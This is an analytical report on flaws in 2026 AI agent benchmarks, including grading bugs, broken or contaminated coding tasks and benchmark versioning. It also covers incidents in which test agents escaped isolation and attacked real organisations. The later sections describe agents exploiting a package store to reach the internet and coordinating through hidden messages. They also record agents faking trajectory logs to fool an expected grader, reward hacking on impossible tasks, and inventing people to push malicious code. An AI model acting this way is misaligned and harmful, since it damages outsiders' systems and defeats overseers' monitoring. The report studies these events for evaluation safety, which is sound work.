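The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied by 3 November, and an outside contributor's fix for the name check was still waiting for approval. The regrading findings therefore lack the confirmation that the HAL findings have. Liu's regrading of Claude Opus 4.5 on the banking tasks matched the official score of 24.74%, which is one reason to trust the regrading findings.

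### A second audit of τ-bench

Chen's October 2026 study, another single-author preprint, found that the same τ-bench grading function, besides leaving behind a list of actions, does not restore the database after carrying out the reference solution. τ-bench's own software is unaffected because it uses the grade immediately and does not read the database again.

Chen's harness scored each conversation by reading the database again after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. Chen had run 4,320 conversations this way, using 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models as the customer, two customer languages and three repetitions.

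To correct the grades, Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals exactly, so the replay seems reliable. The corrected grades lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
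| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

Correcting the scores moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first to third. Its original lead was well within the noise, and the corrected gap between the top two agents is also too small to tell which is better. But both now lead DeepSeek by more than seven points, a difference that was not visible in the recorded scores.

This supports Liu's conclusion that a grading error can produce believable scores and change which agents look best. It is weaker evidence about public leaderboards, since the wrong scores came from Chen's own harness. The two audits also examined overlapping code, so they do not show how common such errors are in other benchmarks.

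Chen also tested how the setup affects results when the grading is correct. One agent sometimes collapsed, which Chen defined as giving at least five nearly empty replies in a row without a tool call. With English documents, it collapsed in 9.8% of its retail conversations. When Chen translated only the tool descriptions into Chinese, the rate was 0.7%, and the success rate was 9.6 points higher. However, the English runs were done earlier, so a change at the model provider could explain part of the difference.

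The language of the simulated customer had no consistent effect. Switching the customer from English to Chinese roughly doubled the agent's collapse rate on retail tasks, from 6.5% to 13.2%, but more than halved it on airline tasks, from 9.7% to 4.3%. These results resemble the effects of memory limits and scaffolds more than the hidden errors in HAL. They are a reason to report the configuration with the score, but they aren't evidence of a fault in the grader.

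### Checks on the grader and the records

Most of Liu's proposed checks would involve publishing information that the harness already has. Leaderboards could state what fraction of conversations the grader scored. Listing the Generalist's graded fraction of 51% beside its accuracy of 0.30 would have alerted readers to the missing grades. For costs, the harness could add up only the outermost log entry for each call, then print the ratio of the total from all entries to this total. A ratio of exactly two would have revealed the double counting.

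Labeling each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's would have revealed the reference solutions in HAL's records. Liu also recommends running the grader's replay in a separate environment or writing its actions to a separate list. A separate environment would also have prevented Chen's error, because the replay would not have changed the agent's database.

For regrading, Liu recommends stating the grader's version, meaning the exact grading code and task data, for every score and publishing a list of the grades that change. This would have shown readers that the old and new airline scores used different criteria. It would not have been enough for the telecom files, because the regrading command can rebuild the wrong environment even when the version label is correct. The command also needs to stop when too many replayed tool calls return different results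 from the originals, which a contributor has proposed as an option for τ²-bench.

A high graded fraction does not show that the grades are right, because Chen's harness graded the conversations but got many of them wrong. Chen's tests check the grader on cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail a task that requires a change, the reference solution must pass, and grading the same finished conversation twice must give the same result. But these tests would have missed the Generalist's problem, because that grader worked properly whenever it ran.

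Chen inserted seven kinds of fault into graders, and the full set of eight tests caught 54 of 57 distinguishable cases. The three misses, each in a different setting, all involved a grader that hid its own internal errors. Since Chen designed both the faults and the tests, the detection rate for unfamiliar faults could be much lower. Chen could not apply the tests to a second, independently written benchmark because its records lacked the information needed to reconstruct the correct final state outside the benchmark's own software.

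## Coding benchmarks that were retired, and one that is maintained like software

The errors on HAL and τ-bench arose in the software around the tasks. Faults in the tasks themselves are harder to fix, because repairing a task changes the test. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of how well agents write software, had such faults in about 16% of its tasks. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

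### What a SWE-bench task asks for

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the developers' fix. The harness then runs two sets of hidden tests on the agent's code. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the agent's repair works. The other passes on the old code and shows whether the repair has broken anything else. The agent's code has to pass every test in both sets.

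The project's own developers wrote these tests, usually to check one particular fix, and some tests rejected other correct fixes. Some issues were also too vague to solve. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10% of these tasks were still flawed. They also found the set rather narrow, since nearly half of it came from Django and an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour each.

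Scores rose quickly at first. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached about 33% in a favourable scaffold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 70% in early 2025. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

### How a test rejects a correct repair

To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems, about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

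In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests start by importing a function of that name. An agent that calls its function `read_type_hint` gets an import error before any test checks a diagram, so it fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

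In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One task comes from a change in which the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one of them. Agents often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

If the other 362 tasks are sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The 59.4% figure is higher because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed. OpenAI could tolerate these flaws in 2024, when agents were weak, but by 2026 they could hide nearly all the remaining progress. An agent that solves half the benchmark fails 250 tasks, and the 82 flawed ones make up at most a third of its failures. An agent that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and the flawed ones could account for 86% of them.

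METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed repairs that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found a valid repair for only one issue. But with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%. A weak agent can also submit a wrong repair to a task whose tests are flawed, so the review may have missed some flawed tests.

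METR's main finding is that the tests also pass inadequate repairs. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' repairs that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes when they saw them again. Some of the rejected repairs were merely untidy, while others did not solve the problem or broke other code. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on their ability.

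### Answers in the training data

The projects, issues and fixes are all public, so models may have trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI began to suspect it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

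OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find an approach that worked. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the human fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the issue. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it might have given some away, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, or how many points this added to its score.

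Contamination makes the flawed tests worse, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass where an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix fails. An Anthropic model later scored 93.9%, so it passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered them or become very good at guessing what the developers would do, and the score doesn't show which.

According to METR, Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to dismiss it. But OpenAI was also admitting that its own screening had missed a lot. The examples are convincing whatever the motive, because anyone can compare an issue with its tests. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, although the page still gives the old estimate of 5 to 10%.

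### The replacement lasts five months

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, and OpenAI had found fewer signs that models remembered them. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). The engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have inclined them to find faults. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the total could also be too low.

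Most of the faults made a task too hard, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. Some tests checked too little and let unfinished work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding these tasks, 23 to 25% of the benchmark was unfair to a capable agent by either review. This is close to the 15 to 24% of tasks that an independent audit found unsolvable, as reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong.

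However, the best model's score of 80.3% means 587 passes, and the engineers considered all but 482 tasks broken, so it must have passed at least 105 of the tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests can explain about 69 of these. The model passed at least 36 others even though they were supposedly too strict, vague or misleading. Cheating is one possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI deletes the later history from its SWE-bench Verified containers to prevent this.

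OpenAI uses benchmark scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what it must do before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. A benchmark fault that hides a model's ability could lead OpenAI to release the model with too few safeguards.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI blamed the way both benchmarks had reused old project work and asked for tasks that experienced developers write specially for testing. Terminal-Bench already had such tasks, but Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, or 31%, about the same share as in SWE-bench Pro. Snorkel AI, a data company that sponsors the benchmark, lists the causes in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*: outside software had changed, resource limits were too tight for valid solutions, or the instructions did not match the tests.

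The maintainers instead repaired the tasks and released them as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The faults therefore mattered little for choosing between agents, but they could have determined whether an agent's score crossed a fixed threshold.

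Version 3.0 replaced the whole set with 74 harder tasks in July 2026, and version 4.0 followed in August. The maintainers calibrated memory, processors and time by the method of Anthropic's resource experiment, and they gave every task a limit of eight hours. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Terminal-Bench gives four reasons for the removals, each of which applied to two tasks:

- Every current model solved the task.
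- Models refused to do it.
- A solution was publicly available.
- It had quality or compatibility problems that nobody had resolved.

A task counts as saturated only when every model size in the latest generation of every family solves it five times out of five. This rule is strict enough that if six models each solved a task 95% of the time, they would pass all 30 attempts only about one time in five, so the task would usually stay in the set. Removing the tasks that models refuse makes the score a cleaner measure of ability, but the benchmark then no longer covers the kind of work in those tasks. For a safety researcher, this could be a loss if the models refused because the tasks looked dangerous.

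### Rerun, regrade or reuse

The maintainers also changed what a version number means. It has three parts, as in 4.1.0, and the part that increases tells users what to do with their old results. Suppose the bookings task belonged to version 4.1.0 and its author made one of these changes:

| Change to the bookings task | New version | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions now say where to put the repaired program | 5.0.0 | Rerun the agents |
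| The tests now accept "3 nights" as well as "3" | 4.2.0 | Regrade the saved work |
| The documentation now explains the task more clearly to users | 4.1.1 | Reuse the scores |

If the instructions change, the agent might act differently, so it has to be run again. The agent never sees the tests, so if only they change, the harness can run the new ones on the program the agent already produced. Changes to the documentation affect neither the agent's behaviour nor the test results.

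Regrading requires a usable copy of the agent's work. Since version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench, the harness has saved the agent's files at the end of each run and copied them into a separate container for grading. This way, it doesn't have to rebuild the work from tool calls like τ²-bench's software did. Grading in a separate container also stops an agent from passing by replacing the `python` command in its own container. Snorkel AI describes a real case in version 4.1, which keeps the same 66 tasks and improves their graders.

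The rules still depend on the maintainers' judgement. They count "pinning moving dependencies" (fixing the version of outside software that a task uses) as a change that lets old scores stand. If that software had already changed, some of those scores came from a slightly different task.

### Harbor and the conversion of other benchmarks

Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, say that the Terminal-Bench team built Harbor because developers wanted to run thousands of containers in the cloud and use any agent with any benchmark. Harbor can do this for other benchmarks once someone converts their tasks to the Terminal-Bench format.

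*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion of more than 80 benchmarks to a common format. With that format, connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents takes 102 pieces of software, one for each benchmark and each agent, rather than the 1,760 it could take if every pairing needed its own.

A conversion can easily change a score, so the team checks each one in two ways. First, the reference solutions must pass the converted tests, and the team must explain any failures. In SWE-bench Pro, for example, 15 of the reference solutions were invalid and nine ran out of time. The team then runs the same agent and model on the original benchmark and on the conversion, usually three times each, and compares the averages. An automated reviewer, up to three trained people and the team's leader also examine the code.

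The comparison accepts any difference that is small relative to the noise, so a noisy benchmark passes more easily than a precise one. It often covers only part of a benchmark, such as 100 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, or 10 of the 1,507 in CyberGym, a security benchmark. A conversion of GAIA2, a test of digital assistants, passed with correct reference solutions for all 800 tasks. Reviewers later examined four of them and found that no agent could pass those tasks, because the converted version never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for.

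Shi and colleagues then ran eight models, each in two scaffolds, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They made three attempts per task, which produced about 300,000 trajectories and cost more than $300,000. Leading models scored above 90% on 13 of the benchmarks. The choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold, whereas the scaffold had mattered more in the earlier experiment with three nearly equal models. This ratio also does not hold for agents in general, because the models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and the scaffolds were all established ones.

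The team also used the runs to look for good hard tasks. It took the 1,311 tasks on which three leading models succeeded at most a third of the time, then had a model and 14 human reviewers check them for faults. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. This agrees with OpenAI's audits, and it makes a low score poor evidence that models still have room to improve on a benchmark.

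The remaining 82 tasks make up Harbor-Index. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 23 of them (28.0%), and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 17. With one attempt at each task, a score of 28% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro is at a disadvantage because it was one of the three models whose failures determined which tasks were chosen.

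### Frozen or maintained

Maintaining a benchmark makes its scores harder to compare over time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists them at 37.3% and 44.5%. Longer time limits, repaired tasks, the removal of tasks that models refused, and different model settings could all have contributed to the changes. A chart combining both versions would show Fable 5 improving by nearly 11 points, even though the model had not changed. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by 2 points between versions, so no single correction would convert old scores into new ones.

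Freezing a benchmark does not keep what it measures constant. The first version of Terminal-Bench had a task to download a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. The files of SWE-bench Verified stayed the same, but more of its answers ended up in training data, so a score of 75% in 2026 did not mean what it would have meant in 2024. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that stale benchmarks are "poor information" rather than neutral, and the history of SWE-bench Verified supports this.

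Researchers comparing a model trained with an alignment method to one trained without it can avoid the problem by running both on the same version. But forecasters and people who set safety thresholds need to compare today's models with last year's, so they need the same models tested on both versions, as METR did when it replaced its tasks. This is expensive, since the 22 entries on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard with a listed cost add up to about $80,000, and a change to the first part of the version number makes all of them out of date. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pay for these runs, so companies on the leaderboard help fund it. The maintainers discuss faults and fixes in public, so rivals can object to a change that favours one company.

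Exam boards repeat some questions from year to year so that they can compare scores across years. Terminal-Bench's maintainers could do the same with the 47 tasks they neither removed nor fixed between versions 3.0 and 4.0, although the new resource limits make even these slightly different. Repeated tasks are also the most likely to end up in training data, so the maintainers would have to keep some of them private.

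Repairs alone will not keep the benchmark useful for long. Version 4.0 added no new tasks, and the best score on it rose from 44.5% for a model released in June 2026 to 64.8% for one released in September. At that pace, agents would solve nearly every task within about six months.

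## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, tasks that no model could solve contributed to agents getting out of OpenAI's test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Broken tasks usually only make an agent's score lower than it should be. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic and AISI had found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations.

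OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all measuring how well models can attack computer systems, with the usual filters against dangerous requests switched off. Outsiders therefore depended on the tests' isolation for protection. The intended isolation failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### Isolation that failed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent learns of a software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. As proof, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of secret data that it should be able to read only after breaking in. OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

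Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. The agents installed software from a shared internal package store, which could reach the internet. They first used the store to leave messages for one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get onto the internet. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

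OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because the flaw they had to use could not produce a working attack. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group.

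Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would also check their trajectories to see how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents spent days looking for a way around the check they expected, and according to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI says instead that they were searching for solutions online. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

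Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. The company was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. A contractor called Irregular had built the environments. According to the instructions, the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

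Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

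Anthropic later found a fourth incident in an environment from the same contractor. AISI has also worked with Irregular, on AISI's research into how many tokens agents need in cyber tests. When several laboratories use the same contractor, its mistakes can affect more than one of them, as a fault in a shared harness can, and a laboratory that did not build the environment may find them harder to notice. Anthropic's later assessment also refers to recent incidents at other companies.

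### Internet access granted for realism

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out. But AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents reached real systems over the internet without escaping their virtual machines, which shows why AISI's sandboxing protocol treats isolation from the host computer and isolation from the network as separate decisions.

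AISI compared an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one, running seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

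Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how likely each model is to act this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts, files and public offers of collaboration on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's behaviour may therefore have raised the count for several others.

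### How the evaluators found out

| Evaluator | When agents reached real organisations | When the evaluator noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | 19–20 July | A security alert, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| Anthropic | From January | 24 July; August for the earliest case | Reviews of stored trajectories |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | A security alert about data leaving a test machine |

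None of the three noticed what had happened through a monitor built to watch the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised messages and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents took down the package store, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

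According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff had also initially treated the problem as an outage. Evaluators usually set aside runs that fail because of infrastructure errors as noise, but here the agents' behaviour had caused the error.

Anthropic's review of stored trajectories relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and it missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR. They included the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million trajectories for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. This makes another serious case unlikely, but the result depends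 on how well Claude recognises such behaviour in other models' records.

### Halted tests and damaged results

The first consequence was lost testing time. Between 20 and 28 July, three of the main organisations that measure dangerous cyber capabilities interrupted that work. OpenAI had paused its cyber tests for only about two days in early July, but on 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model. Its report of 26 August describes ExploitGym as disabled and says that less risky cyber tests would not resume automatically. If ExploitGym was still off when the report came out, the halt had lasted at least 37 days. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. AISI ended its related tests on 28 July and cut its staff's access to the most capable models.

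Cutting off access to OpenAI's internal model also made the incident harder to study. METR could read what the agents had done but could not run the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Nobody could restart an agent partway through the attack, change what it had seen, and test whether it would still take part. Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its own models, and the results changed its view of what had gone wrong.

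Some of the results also became meaningless. If all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can score only 78%, and its failures on those tasks don't measure the limits of its skill. An agent that had submitted a generated flag would have passed without attacking anything, since OpenAI did not check how agents got their flags. Agents that share discoveries no longer provide separate measurements. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them, but they were concentrated on the hardest tasks, where a success would matter most for estimating what a model can do.

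Even the trajectories became less trustworthy. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their flags, so they developed ways to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 trajectories, or about 7%. The cases it saw were small trials, but it could not rule out larger ones that were better hidden. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but a researcher would need to settle this before using the trajectories.

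METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The incident provided some evidence about capability, because the agents got through a real company's defences, which are a more demanding test than a benchmark. However, hundreds of agents worked together, and some sacrificed their own tasks to gain information for the others. Their success is a lower limit on what such a group can do, but it is less clear what one agent could have done alone.

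Part of the damage to AISI's results came from the tasks. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could solve the range only by going beyond the intended task. A comparison between the two ranges would then partly measure how clearly AISI had written the instructions.

### AISI's new controls

AISI announced three changes. It is giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that all its other evaluations already had, and its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It will also design tests on the assumption that a capable agent may go beyond its task, and will do more to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

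On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By then, it had resumed at least some tests of agents' cyber behaviour. Three days earlier, it had reported how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, this time in simulations. A simulated internet protects outsiders, but the evaluator has to build everything the agent might try to contact.

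The main difficulty with tighter network controls is that they can block things a real attacker could get, such as details of a newly published flaw or an unusual tool. A test agent may then fail only because it lacked them. An evaluator can offer a limited set of approved tools and sites, but has to guess in advance which ones the agent will need. OpenAI's package store was a compromise of this kind, and the agents escaped through it. OpenAI now plans to put two independent layers of network isolation around its riskier tests, so that one faulty service is not enough to let an agent out.

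Monitoring during a run reduces realism less, since an agent can work normally until it goes out of bounds, but the monitor has to recognise when that happens. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different type, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor is safer if it also checks the network connections directly.

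Checking that tasks have solutions seems the easiest of AISI's changes, and it would improve the scores as well as safety. Writing clearer instructions would also be easy. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the company thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such limits would do little harm to a capability test, but they would change what a propensity test measures, because researchers may want to know whether a model leaves strangers' computers alone without being told to.

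### A fault in the test or in the model?

Anthropic has given two different answers. In July, it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the test setup. Its models had been told they had no internet access, so they could reasonably treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. They had also been told to attack something. The affected models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic's customers get, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

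In its later assessment, Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness, where it keeps pursuing the task even though this could cause harm. To test whether biased reasoning explained the behavior, the researchers restarted the models at points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw.

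Mythos 5 mostly carried on as evidence that its environment was real became clearer, even though it acknowledged a greater risk of harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better instructions might have prevented much of that incident. The internal research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but the model continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so its original decision may have been luck.

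Confusion also does not easily explain the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. METR found that they realised the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90% took part. That figure does not represent the model's general behaviour, because these agents had already found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in an unusual situation, citing the impossible tasks, the long time the agents had to work and the influence of other agents' messages. It later found the behaviour much rarer when the model ran with its product's scaffold and instructions.

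AISI also blames both. Its choices made the behaviour possible, but some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the range as intended, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. On 23 October it published a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

The OpenAI case does not look like a publicity stunt, because the victim reported the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. Some commentators suspected a stunt to make the models look powerful, according to Pinsent Masons.

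OpenAI's findings about training make the two explanations harder to separate. Some of the tasks used to train the internal research model had also been accidentally impossible, or had flaws that let an agent get the answer without doing the work. Agents that found a way around the rules received rewards, and during one training run they probed their surroundings more and more often. So faulty training tasks probably helped teach the model the behaviour that faulty tasks in ExploitGym later brought out. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but would not have stopped the model from learning to look for a way out.

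## Tests of behaviour that the agent may recognise as tests

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computers outside its assigned task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its plain research prompts with its product's scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before any user message). Capability scores also change with the scaffold, but evaluators measuring capability can try several scaffolds and keep the best result.

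A propensity has no best result to keep. It is an average over the situations an agent will meet:

rate in use = Σ f(s) × p(s)

Here f(s) is the share of the agent's work done in situation s, and p(s) is how often the agent misbehaves there. A laboratory can measure p(s) in situations it builds, but it usually has to guess f(s), and small details can change p(s) a lot. A test is itself a situation, so an agent that would delete a hotel's awkward bookings during ordinary work may leave them alone if it works out that someone is testing it.

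### One behaviour, two rates

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. The post does not report the two rates behind this ratio or the number of runs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the experiments preliminary and in one passage names Codex, the company's coding agent, instead of ChatGPT.

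OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes rates for what seems to be the same test. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure, such as an internal package registry with a security flaw. An agent that can't solve its assigned problem can attack this honeypot instead. At the highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for Sol, perhaps because that figure covers other levels of effort.

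Suppose the rate of break-ins is 55% in the research setup and 0.55% in the product's setup. The test consists of unusually hard hacking tasks, some of them probably impossible, and ChatGPT's customers get a model with different instructions and several safeguards. Reporting only the first number could therefore mislead readers into thinking that customers regularly set off break-ins.

A reader who saw only the second number could wrongly conclude that the model is nearly harmless in settings without the product's prompt, including the research environment where the July attack began. Even a rate of 0.55% would mean about 5,500 attacks in a million comparable runs. An evaluator could also easily miss attacks this rare, since a test of 200 runs would produce none about a third of the time.

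The ratio also does not show what caused the difference. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so the model may be following instructions. Or the product's scaffold may look like real work, while a bare research prompt looks like a contest where the goal is to break in. OpenAI reports the combined effect of changing the scaffold and the prompt. To separate the two effects, it would need to test each scaffold with each prompt.

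Other tests on Astra and Sol changed only the instructions:

| Test and model | Original instructions | Added instructions or information |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outside targets during cyber tasks, Astra | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Unintended harm in office software, Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
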